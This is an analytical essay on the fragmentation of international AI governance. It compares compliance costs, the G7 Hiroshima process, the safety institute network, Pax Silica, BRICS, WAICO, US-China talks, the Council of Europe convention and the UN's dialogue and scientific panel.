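Many organisations expect the patchwork of rules to be expensive. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, warns of incompatible rules that raise compliance costs. CEIMIA's *Policy Brief* adds that small companies will find it harder to enter the market, large ones will strengthen their position by building their own compliance systems, and governments may have to pay later to repair incompatible standards. These predictions are sensible, but CEIMIA's brief gives no figures for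 any of them.

The full *Aiming for AI Interoperability* report cites a 2023 APEC finding that effective digital trade rules increase digital trade by between 11% and 44% in successive years. The range is wide and covers digital trade rules in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI laws. CEIMIA did not itself measure the cost of fragmented AI rules. It recommends that others carry out economic impact studies, and suggests tracking whether small companies report lower compliance costs as standards spread.

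Google.org funded the report, and Google would save money if the regimes it has to comply with were more alike. One of the report's four authors works for Armilla AI, which assesses and insures AI systems, and the report recommends more certification. The report declares no conflicts of interest. Its claim that fragmentation favours large companies is somewhat more credible because it is not especially convenient for Google.

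The European Commission estimated the cost of its own law in a 2021 impact assessment, which drew on a study it had paid for. The assessment estimated that the requirements would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Verification could add another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to about 5% to 9% of the system's price. But this was a forecast based on assumptions about the work involved, and legislators changed the law considerably afterwards. It also covers only one regime, so it doesn't measure the cost of complying with several.

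The extra cost of having separate rules is harder to calculate than the total cost of compliance. Suppose Orrin spends €40,000 a year on A's audit and €10,000 on B's notices, or €50,000 in all. If A and B adopted a common rule that required only the audit, Orrin would still spend €40,000, so the separate rules cost it an extra €10,000. If the common rule required both everywhere, Orrin might spend more than it does now. It would be a mistake to attribute the whole €50,000 to fragmentation, because that total includes money Orrin would spend on compliance even under a common rule.

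A fair calculation would also include the rules' benefits to people in A and B. If B dropped its notices to match A, Orrin would save €10,000, but applicants in B would no longer learn that a program had ranked them. Whether that change is worthwhile depends on how well the audits protect applicants, which again raises the problem of measuring outcomes.

The argument that separate rules burden small companies more than large ones is easier to support. Much of the work of compliance, such as reading a law and setting up a reporting system, costs about the same however many customers a company has. A €50,000 compliance cost is 5% of annual revenue for a company that takes in €1 million, but 0.0005% for one that takes in €10 billion. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* compares this to mobile phones in the 1990s and early 2000s, when two network standards competed. Large companies such as Nokia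 and Qualcomm could afford to deal with the split, while small handset makers often couldn't support both. Two different reporting forms are a milder problem for a small AI company than technically incompatible networks were for those handset makers.

Waiting to align the rules could also be expensive. The report describes the EU's INSPIRE Directive, which required member states to make their geographical data compatible after national mapping agencies had spent years building separate systems, so the agencies had to refit them. Denmark cut its costs by combining the work with its wider plans for digital government, but Greece and Italy ended up with one system for domestic use and another for the EU. The report contrasts this with the telegraph, for which twenty countries agreed on common standards in 1865, while their networks were still growing, and avoided much of this expense.

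The report takes its four case studies mostly from Europe and North America and acknowledges that different choices might have led to different lessons. Laws may also be easier to change than technical systems, since the EU and Colorado both rewrote major AI rules before those rules had applied. The comparison with INSPIRE is strongest for the databases, logs and testing tools that companies and regulators build to carry out the laws. If A and B agreed today on what an incident report should contain, Halden and its competitors could build one reporting system, whereas after ten years without an agreement they might have to connect several old ones.

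## Do small groups lead to wider agreement or to rival blocs?

If countries A and B agree on a common incident report, country C can adopt it later without negotiating anything. C's officials avoid having to design their own form, and companies like Halden will encourage them to copy it because their staff already know how to fill it in. If enough countries do the same, a form that two governments wrote becomes widely used. Supporters of small-group processes such as the G7 hope that agreement on AI governance will spread this way.

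A small group can also create rival blocs by reserving benefits for its members. Suppose countries A and B make most of the world's advanced chips and sell them first to countries that join their partnership. C joins and gets chips. D, which A regards as a rival, has no hope of joining, so it starts its own organisation and offers members cheap models and training. Political scientists call D's move competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the rules of an older one. If C also joins D's organisation, A may ask it to leave.

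Whether a small group leads to wider agreement or becomes a rival bloc probably depends on what its members share. Groups that share reporting forms and test methods have a reason to let outsiders in, because a form becomes more useful to everyone as more countries adopt it. Groups that share scarce technology, such as chips, have a reason to be choosy, since each new member competes for the same supply and a rival that gets the technology grows stronger.

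### The G7's Hiroshima process

The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU taking part) wrote its code for AI developers in 2023 without China, India or any country in Africa or Latin America. Australia, Singapore and South Korea later backed the code at the Seoul summit, and in May 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group for the process with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members.

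Companies have been slower to take part, and only 24 organisations had filed reports by late November 2025. Officials updated the OECD's reporting framework in May 2026, around the time of a meeting of the G7's digital ministers, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The new version draws on more data sources. Officials are also encouraging companies to use the OECD's categories for AI incidents, which would make reports easier to compare.

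But the G7's own leaders seem to have lost interest in the Hiroshima process. They met at Évian in France a month later and adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned it. They did want to replace isolated national rules on children's online safety with a harmonised framework, though only among advanced economies. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt joined the discussions as partners.

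The Hiroshima process is still the best example of a text spreading beyond the small group that wrote it, since the EU's code of practice draws on it. But it has spread mainly among governments that already cooperated with the G7, and supporting a voluntary code requires little of them.

### The network of safety institutes

Ten countries and the EU planned this network at Seoul. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Kenya had not attended the Seoul leaders' session, so the group had already admitted one outsider. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" as the UK and the US had already done with their own institutes.

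The members share test methods and do not write rules. For the first meeting, American, British and Singaporean testers tried out a joint test on Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Later rounds covered AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and more languages. Joint tests are useful because two institutes can get different results from the same model if one phrases its questions differently or gives the model more attempts. A government that wants to rely on another's results needs to know about such differences.

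The network's ten members could also influence companies through the EU's code of practice. If the AI Office endorses the network's risk information, that information could affect how any developer that has signed the code checks a powerful model.

China is not a member of the network. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched its own initiative with much the same purpose and invited organisations worldwide to pool their capacity for testing models, as Tanner and colleagues report. A second group of testers does little harm if both groups use the same tests, but there is a danger that they will use different ones. At a Brookings discussion in July, held under rules that keep speakers anonymous, some participants thought that the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents.

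A 2024 paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a way to make outsiders want to join. It proposes building on the network until countries share safeguards for frontier models, then letting only countries with certified safeguards import the most advanced chips. Exporters could enforce this because few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, while each good the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has six to 59 manufacturers.

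This would be a club with a safety test for entry, which a rival could in principle pass by adopting the rules. The plan assumes that training the best models will keep requiring huge numbers of advanced chips. By the paper's own account, better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the plan. It also depends on the exporting countries applying the test honestly to countries they distrust.

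### Pax Silica

In December 2025, the US State Department launched a group called Pax Silica with a non-binding declaration about supply chains for semiconductors, AI and critical minerals, not safety rules. Its members include Japan, South Korea and Australia. Ten more joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Italy joined in July, bringing the total to 25, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

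Pax Silica has gained members quickly, but its practical output is still small. On 1 July, the State Department invited applications for three funding agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million. The plan begins with a trial in Panama, where ports and customs officers would use a shared system to verify the origin of chips and minerals and speed up their shipment. If the trial works, other members would get the system.

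Several participants in the Brookings discussion asked what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public framework or roadmap. Many signatories wanted assurances that they would keep access to American frontier models, because the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Some of these governments may have joined more to avoid losing that access than to write common rules.

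The best evidence that Pax Silica could become a bloc is a draft State Department letter, described in an August 2026 Reuters story that The Indian Express carried as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race with China*. In the letter, officials wrote that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that it was hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining China's. The letter was addressed to everyone who had signed a broader American statement on AI in June, including some countries outside Pax Silica.

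The letter shows what some officials wanted, not yet what the government requires, because Reuters could not find out when the United States planned to send it or whether officials would change it first. The passages Reuters quotes also do not mention any rule that a country in both groups would break. Pax Silica's declaration is not binding, and the Chinese organisation's founding agreement does not forbid its members from joining other groups. This is therefore not a conflict of rules in the sense used for Orrin's two markets, because a country could keep all its formal promises to both sides, though it could still lose its place in the American group.

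### The BRICS statement

BRICS, a group of large emerging economies with 11 members, issued its leaders' statement on the global governance of AI in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025. Anna Sytnik (2026) writes in a column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant that leaders meeting in Delhi in September 2026 confirmed that they intended to carry out the statement. She reports that they are creating a training platform called BRICS Connect, a network of business incubators, an innovation fund and a research archive, and have started to coordinate on standards. But they have not created a permanent body for AI.

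Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS, expects China's new organisation to fill that gap. BRICS members disagree about the organisation. Seven of the 11 have signed its founding agreement: China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Iran. India, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have not. The Emirates have joined Pax Silica instead, and Saudi Arabia, whose status in BRICS is ambiguous, relies on direct deals with American companies for its AI infrastructure. The Delhi declaration welcomed the annual AI conference in Shanghai but did not mention the organisation that governments had founded there the day before the conference opened.

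India has its own reasons to keep its distance. It too wants to speak for developing countries, and it held its New Delhi summit partly to do so. Sytnik thinks India could join later if the organisation gave its members real influence over decisions. China will chair BRICS in 2027 and may raise the matter then. For now, the 11 governments have a joint statement on AI but disagree about which institution should act on it.

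### WAICO after July 2026

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 12 August, China's foreign minister was speaking of 38 founding states.

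Governments that sign the agreement must also approve it at home. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on 10 November that China was the first of the 38 to do so and was still preparing the organisation for full operation. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China hoped more countries would join, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

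Any state can join WAICO, and each member has one vote in its council. The council is supposed to decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 founders ratified and voted, that majority would be 26, so China would need the votes of 25 other members to pass a decision and 12 to block one.

China has more influence over the work around the votes. WAICO's headquarters is in Shanghai, and the Chinese government keeps the official copy of the agreement and the record of who has joined. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that the agreement creates only two organs, the council and a secretariat. Sytnik points out that the agreement provides no permanent, independent body of technical experts, although WAICO intends to help align AI rules and technical standards. The secretariat will therefore probably prepare many of the proposals that governments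 vote on. With the council's approval, WAICO can accept voluntary donations from states, companies and individuals. The agreement does not limit one donor's share or require a public register of donations.

Observers disagree about whether WAICO will write rules. Magliveras considers what would happen if it produced binding principles, which it could do without a new treaty. The United Nations would then find it hard to leave WAICO out of its own discussions on AI, and a text that began with 38 governments could influence many more. In that case a small group would have led to wider agreement, with China's organisation in the role that the G7 wanted for itself. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, a collection of comments by European analysts, Veronika Blablová doubts that rule-making is the right place to start. Chinese officials talk mostly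 about development, joint innovation and narrowing the gap between countries with AI and those without it.

China's first offers fit Blablová's description. According to Sytnik, Beijing has promised developing countries 5,000 training places, centres for applying AI, and a weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries. These could be valuable even if WAICO never agreed on any rules. They also give poorer governments a reason to join that has little to do with how they want to regulate AI.

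Some people in the Brookings discussion dismissed WAICO's launch as mostly optics, with no Western and few African participants. They were right that no G7 or EU country had signed, but their claim about Africa seems inconsistent with the list of signatories. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, on a technology news site, lists ten African countries among the first 29 signatories, including Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa. Three of the eight countries that signed at the end of July are also African. They may have meant that few African leaders came in person. Their complaint that WAICO had made no clear commitments was fairer, since it was a week old and had not yet adopted any rules.

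### Fifteen institutions on one scale

A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure how far the proposed organisation stood from existing ones. They chose 15 instruments and institutions, read a founding text for each, and scored how strongly it emphasised seven groups of principles. A principle received 0, 0.5 or 1. They then combined five of the scores into an index:

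orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Scores can range from −2 to +3. The EU's AI Act scores −2.0, which requires full marks for rights and safety and zero for sovereignty, development and openness. WAICO's proposed design scores +2.0. A text could get that score with full marks for sovereignty, development and openness and half marks for both rights and safety (3 − 1 = 2), or with full marks for two of the first three and zero for everything else. Because the index measures a balance, it can't by itself show how much a text emphasizes safety.

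Guey and colleagues also scored how open each institution's membership is, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body. The table gives the scores for 11 of the 15 institutions.

| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Breadth of membership |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| BRICS statement | +2.0 | 0.40 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | +1.5 | 1.00 |
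| African Union strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| ASEAN guide | 0.0 | 0.33 |
| Bletchley declaration | −1.0 | 0.60 |
| Network of safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | −1.5 | 0.30 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that a second pole is forming in AI governance. The Western bodies mostly admit members that share certain values, and they concentrate on rights and safety. WAICO would admit any sovereign state and concentrate on development. Among the 15, only China's 2023 initiative, which is a declaration rather than an organisation, combines open membership with such a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues expect WAICO to act less as a rival rule-maker than as "a caucus with an address", where developing countries could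 agree on positions to take to larger forums.

The position Guey and colleagues describe is less empty than they suggest. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to all, gets their top mark for its emphasis on development, and scores +1.0. If a second reader gave it half a point more on one principle, it would tie with China's 2023 initiative. Guey and colleagues say that reasonable readers could score the texts differently, and they have not yet tested how closely independent coders would agree.

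The choice of cases limits the study more seriously. Guey and colleagues picked prominent institutions to represent four blocs: Western bodies, UN bodies, regional strategies from developing countries, and groups led by China. A sample chosen this way can show how the blocs' founding texts differ, but not that AI governance as a whole divides into blocs. The study also codes texts rather than countries, so it doesn't record when a state belongs to bodies in different blocs. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, though the team published its scores and data for others to check.

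The coding of WAICO relied on what Chinese officials had said about it, because nothing else existed yet. On a separate five-point scale for how developed an institution is, WAICO scored 1 and the AI Act scored 5. WAICO's score is now out of date because the July agreement gave it a charter, voting rules, a list of founders and provision for a secretariat. Each of these earns a point on the scale, although the secretariat has not yet started work.

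The researchers also predicted that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, that its agreement would contain no political test for entry, and that its membership would overlap little with that of the Global Partnership on AI. All three predictions have held so far. Of the 37 signatories named in the two lists, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also take part in the Global Partnership. But these predictions were fairly safe, since China had offered open membership from the start and few American allies were likely to sign.

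Studies of larger samples find a less orderly pattern. *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* (Geith) set out to map the scale, diversity, density and hierarchy of international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024. According to Guey and colleagues, Geith and two colleagues later coded more than a hundred institutions and found no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe, and only weak differences in what they do. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) also describes the institutions as new and partly overlapping.

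If many institutions do similar work, the field looks more crowded than divided. But Geith's mapping covers how institutions relate, not what they value, and it ends before the BRICS statement, Pax Silica and WAICO, so it can't show whether blocs have formed since 2024. The smaller study includes the BRICS statement and WAICO but not Pax Silica, so neither study covers both sides of the current rivalry.

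### Countries that belong to several groups

Judging by their membership lists, Pax Silica and WAICO look like rival blocs, since only Kazakhstan is on both. But about two thirds of the UN's 193 members have not themselves signed either one, so most governments have not yet chosen a side, although some of them are in Pax Silica because the EU signed.

Kazakhstan's reasons for joining both are mostly practical. According to RUSI, it wants to depend less on oil and cannot make the technology it needs. Its two national supercomputers run on American chips, and it had to wait for an American export licence to finish the first. An American company plans to equip a $10 billion data centre in Ekibastuz, and the country's two main Kazakh-language models are based on models published by Meta. China supplies other parts of the system. President Tokayev also wants a say in the rules, and at the WAICO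 launch he sat beside Xi Jinping and spoke second.

Other countries have ties that don't fit a division into two blocs. Kenya helped found both the safety institute network and WAICO. The United Arab Emirates belongs to both BRICS and Pax Silica. Singapore, a member of Pax Silica and the safety institute network, is considering an invitation to WAICO, while Bangladesh chose to be a WAICO observer. Brazil signed the WAICO agreement a month after taking part in the G7's discussions at Évian. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that some companies were also turning to Chinese models where American ones were too expensive or hard to get, or were using both.

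These overlaps are good evidence against closed blocs but weaker evidence that rules will converge, because a country can join two groups as insurance and do very little in either. Kenya's testers could do more to help rules converge by taking the network's methods to WAICO, since members of both groups might then judge a model in the same way, but nothing so far suggests that anyone has asked them to.

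Countries that belong to both groups are also under the most pressure. If the United States sent its letter and removed Kazakhstan, other governments would learn they had to choose, and Singapore would have a strong reason to decline China's invitation. If it let Kazakhstan stay, joining both would become safer for everyone else. Kazakhstan was still in both groups in late October 2026.

### Direct talks between the United States and China

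The smallest possible group for governing the most powerful models would be the United States and China. The US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to UN figures that Tanner and colleagues cite. In July, participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that much would come of the UN's September meetings unless the two countries cooperated on specific matters, such as how to respond when someone misuses a model that anyone can download.

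After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. If a stolen model attacked power stations in both countries, officials could use the channel to explain quickly that neither government was behind the attack. The two governments would first need to agree on which incidents to report. This could take some time even among allies, since European and American definitions differ.

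Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The two accounts are compatible, but neither contains a rule that officials could apply to a particular model.

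The most specific promise is also the least secure. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

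## Would a treaty or a central body hold together better?

Either government could drop the military AI agreement that Bessent described, and it would break no written promise. A treaty would make such promises legally binding, and a central organisation could check whether governments kept them. People who call the summit declarations weak usually want one or the other. But governments can write a vague treaty, refuse to join a strict one, or create an organisation that does very little. A fair comparison therefore has to look at the treaties and organisations that governments have actually created.

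Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and labour institutions. They define centralisation as putting an issue under the authority of a single body, and treat it as a matter of degree. For example, the World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees most international trade rules, while hundreds of environmental agreements have no common authority above them. The paper predates ChatGPT and the first summit, and covers centralisation in general rather than a particular design for an AI body.

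### Power and cost

Where treaties overlap and nobody has authority over all of them, governments can work against themselves for decades. From 1987, governments used the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs don't damage the ozone layer, but they are potent greenhouse gases, so their use worsened climate change. The UN's environment programme couldn't settle the matter because governments don't have to defer to it when their treaties conflict. Governments eventually agreed on the Kigali Amendment to the protocol, which phases HFCs down over a long period.

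The aims clashed more than the rules strictly conflicted, since a manufacturer could have avoided both kinds of chemical. AI bodies could make a similar mistake if one promoted freely downloadable models to help poorer countries while another tried to stop dangerous models from spreading.

The WTO shows what a powerful central body can do. Its members must treat all other members equally in trade, and common trade rules had much less force before it existed. Negotiators of environmental treaties were so wary of breaching WTO rules that they avoided using or even discussing trade measures, such as import restrictions. Cihon and colleagues cite this "chilling effect" as evidence of the WTO's power, but it is also a warning that a strong AI organisation focused mostly on trade could make other bodies afraid to write safety rules.

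Centralisation should also save money. Governments that belong to many bodies pay for travel to each one's meetings and write a separate report for each, while the bodies' staff duplicate one another's work. Lawyers call this problem "treaty congestion" in environmental governance. In AI, every new body also has to recruit from the same small pool of machine learning experts.

### Slow to build and hard to repair

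The first argument against centralisation is that it is slow. Governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on climate change for three years and then waited eight more for it to take effect. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Negotiating time grew more than elevenfold while the number of parties grew less than sevenfold, although the later round also covered harder subjects, such as services and intellectual property.

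Cihon and colleagues expected AI negotiations to be especially slow because a few states have far more at stake than the rest and companies know much more about the technology than most governments do. Both conditions still hold. While negotiations continue, companies could establish practices that would be hard to undo later.

A central body can also be brittle once it exists. As *From Firms to Computation* also argues, a single institution is easier for lobbyists to capture, and Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. But powerful states and companies can afford to send people to every forum and weaker ones can't, so having many forums also creates a risk of capture.

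Old institutions are also hard to change. The International Labour Organization had great difficulty reforming its procedures in the 1990s. A global AI body might discredit later, better proposals if it failed publicly, or block them if it survived without achieving anything. Designers can reduce these risks by making rules expire unless members renew them, or by letting the body take on new subjects one at a time.

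### What the Paris Agreement gave up

Governments that want a treaty with many members usually have to accept weaker duties. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, expected the US Senate to reject strong legal obligations, so they let each country set its own pledge and had the others review it. This allowed the US president to join without the Senate's approval. The United States later withdrew anyway, leaving the remaining members with the weaker terms.

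Cihon and colleagues doubt that a central AI body could have both wide membership and strict rules. The summit declarations are an extreme case of this problem. The New Delhi declaration has around 90 endorsers but imposes no duties on them. Governments could use fragmentation to get firmer rules by splitting the subject into separate treaties, for example on testing standards and on liability for military AI, so that powerful states can join some without accepting all of them.

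### Moving to a friendlier forum

When many bodies could handle an issue, governments can choose the one that suits them. They can move the issue elsewhere, abandon an organisation, create a new one, or play several off against each other. Rich countries moved intellectual property in this way. They resisted efforts by the UN's trade and development conference to deal with it, pushed it towards the World Intellectual Property Organization, and then moved it to the WTO over the protests of developing countries. The United States has led most of the successful moves.

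Forum shopping can also rescue a stalled negotiation. Campaigners against landmines gave up on the UN's conventional weapons talks and helped win a ban through a new treaty, signed in Ottawa. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same, but the states with the most advanced weapons may stay out of the new forum. Companies also choose between forums. Leading AI firms joined the OECD's expert group on AI but seemed to give UN internet meetings a lower priority.

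A central body would make forum shopping harder and give governments an obvious place to coordinate. But separate bodies sometimes coordinate on their own. The WTO grew out of an earlier trade agreement and many regional and sectoral ones, but this took decades, during which forum shopping and inaction were common. AI regulators may not be able to wait that long, since decisions about a shared input such as computing power affect almost every use of AI.

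Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could help, but that locking in a bad one would be "a fate worse than fragmentation". In the meantime, they want someone, perhaps the OECD, to monitor whether existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps. They also warn that institutional structure may not be the underlying problem. The WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had American support from the start, and may only have formalised American power. If so, a new organisation would do little to reduce the rivalry that divides governments on AI.

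### Who would build it

The abstract of Maas's later book, the Institute for Law & AI's *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, adds to the 2020 paper that AI may change the international law and institutions meant to govern it, so those institutions have to be able to adapt. For example, inspectors might use AI to monitor compliance with arms control or environmental treaties, which could make some agreements easier to enforce.

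*Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman's (2026) review of the book, describes its other suggestions. Maas is sceptical of banning AI techniques, because most have both harmless and harmful uses, and prefers rules about what systems can do. For military AI, he would let small groups of like-minded experts settle norms first, even if this divides the field further.

Chesterman admires Maas's book but thinks it neglects power. He says Maas writes "we" more than 400 times without explaining why the people able to create a global institution would want to. States can restrict chip exports and close their markets, and a few private companies decide what frontier models to build, how quickly, and when to release them. The UN's Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024, has the same gap. Governments committed themselves to making their own digital laws comply with human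 rights, but only "called on" companies to respect those rights.

Chesterman also argues that major new institutions follow crises. The League of Nations came after the First World War, the UN after the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Montreal Protocol is a partial exception, since governments acted quickly on the ozone layer without a war. If Chesterman is right, the choice in 2026 is between today's patchwork and whatever modest agreements governments will accept without a crisis. The Council of Europe has produced the most ambitious of these agreements.

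### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Its AI convention, which governments began signing in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires countries that join to make sure AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to have measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and risk assessment. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the system's decisions. Each country also needs an independent body to oversee compliance and must report on its progress within two years of joining.

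These are real duties of a kind that no summit declaration contains, but the exemptions are wide. Orrin's hiring program illustrates them.

| What happens with the program | Does the convention apply? |
|---|---|
| A city council uses it to rank applicants | Yes |
| A private employer uses it | The country must address the risks, but can choose "other appropriate measures" over the convention's principles |
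| An intelligence agency uses it to protect national security | The country need not apply the convention, but must respect human rights law |
| The army uses it for national defence | No |
| Orrin tests an unreleased version | No, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

The rule on private companies was a concession to the United States. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* explains that the United States and its non-European allies wanted the opt-out, and that the EU compromised because the Americans might otherwise have left the talks. The Paris Agreement involved the same kind of compromise.

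So far the bargain has produced a signature but no ratification. Signing signals support, while ratifying makes a state legally bound. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel and the EU. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention takes effect at least three months after five signatories, including at least three Council member states, have ratified it. Even if enough signatories had ratified in the week of 23 October, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

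The EU's ratification changes little for companies, because the EU declared that it would apply the convention to private firms mainly through its existing AI Act. Norway promised to apply the convention's principles to private companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", because it has the form of a binding treaty but for now mostly lets governments express a position. They gain a reputation for supporting human rights without having to change their laws yet. A signature still has some legal effect, since signatories must not defeat a treaty's purpose while they decide whether to ratify it. Some delay before ratification is normal, because parliaments and ministries have to approve a treaty and may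 need to prepare new laws. Governments may also be wary of the conference of member countries, which would interpret the convention and monitor how governments carry it out.

The convention is unlikely to bind the two countries leading in frontier AI. GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a December 2025 brief from a Berlin think tank, calls American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. China took no part in the negotiations and could join only by invitation, after the convention takes effect and with every member's consent. Even if both joined, the exemption for unreleased systems would exclude much of the work inside AI laboratories. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* adds that the convention gives its members no duties specific to general-purpose models. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, might ratify, but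 it too could choose how to deal with private companies.

### The case for using it as an anchor

GPPi nevertheless wants the EU to use the convention as an anchor for global AI governance. Its principles are general enough to still apply as technology changes, and members can add more specific protocols later. The Council of Europe has also brought non-European countries into earlier treaties, including one on cybercrime. Eight signed its data protection convention, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026).

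GPPi describes a three-level system that other governments could copy. The convention supplies the principles, and a voluntary method called HUDERIA helps officials and companies assess an AI system's effects on human rights. Laws such as the AI Act set the detailed requirements. Countries could write different laws based on the same principles, which would make the laws easier to compare.

This is plausible for hiring, policing and welfare, where the convention's concern with rights fits the problem, but less convincing for frontier AI. The convention also has no clear procedure for verifying what governments report, so its members would have to design one. Strict checks would improve compliance but might deter countries that have not yet joined. In 2025 GPPi thought five ratifications were likely, but almost a year later there was still only one. While the convention is not in force, it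 can influence how officials draft laws, but nobody can rely on it to settle a disagreement.

### The UN's forum and its scientists

The UN has much wider membership and asks for less. Its General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the mandate, which is for governments and others to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". The mandate does not give the Dialogue power to write or enforce rules.

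According to CADE, more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers, attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. They discussed AI's opportunities, the divide between countries with and without AI, safety, and human rights. The two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary of where views seemed to be converging. The summary isn't a negotiated agreement, and the delegations adopted no common rules.

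Tanner and colleagues report that organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank help building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke mainly about growth and AI adoption. At the Brookings discussion later that month, some participants saw the session as the first real chance for developing countries to influence global AI governance, while others found it abstract.

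The chairs of the UN's scientific panel, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations in its first report because they thought recommendations would politicise its work. The panel plans a brief on how well different governance instruments work. There is still no systematic comparison of countries' rules, and the brief could be a first step towards one.

Neither body is secure. The panel has a three-year remit, and the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

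Even UN officials have low expectations of a treaty. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, said that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate.

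Officials at the agency are therefore putting more effort into technical standards, including one from March 2025 for testing general-purpose models. Standards can spread without a treaty, because companies that follow them find it easier to sell abroad. But the people who write a test partly decide what counts as safe, and Stokel-Walker found Chinese institutions much better organised in this work than Western companies. Moving AI governance from treaties to standards would be another case of forum shopping, and it would favour whoever sends the most engineers to write the standards.

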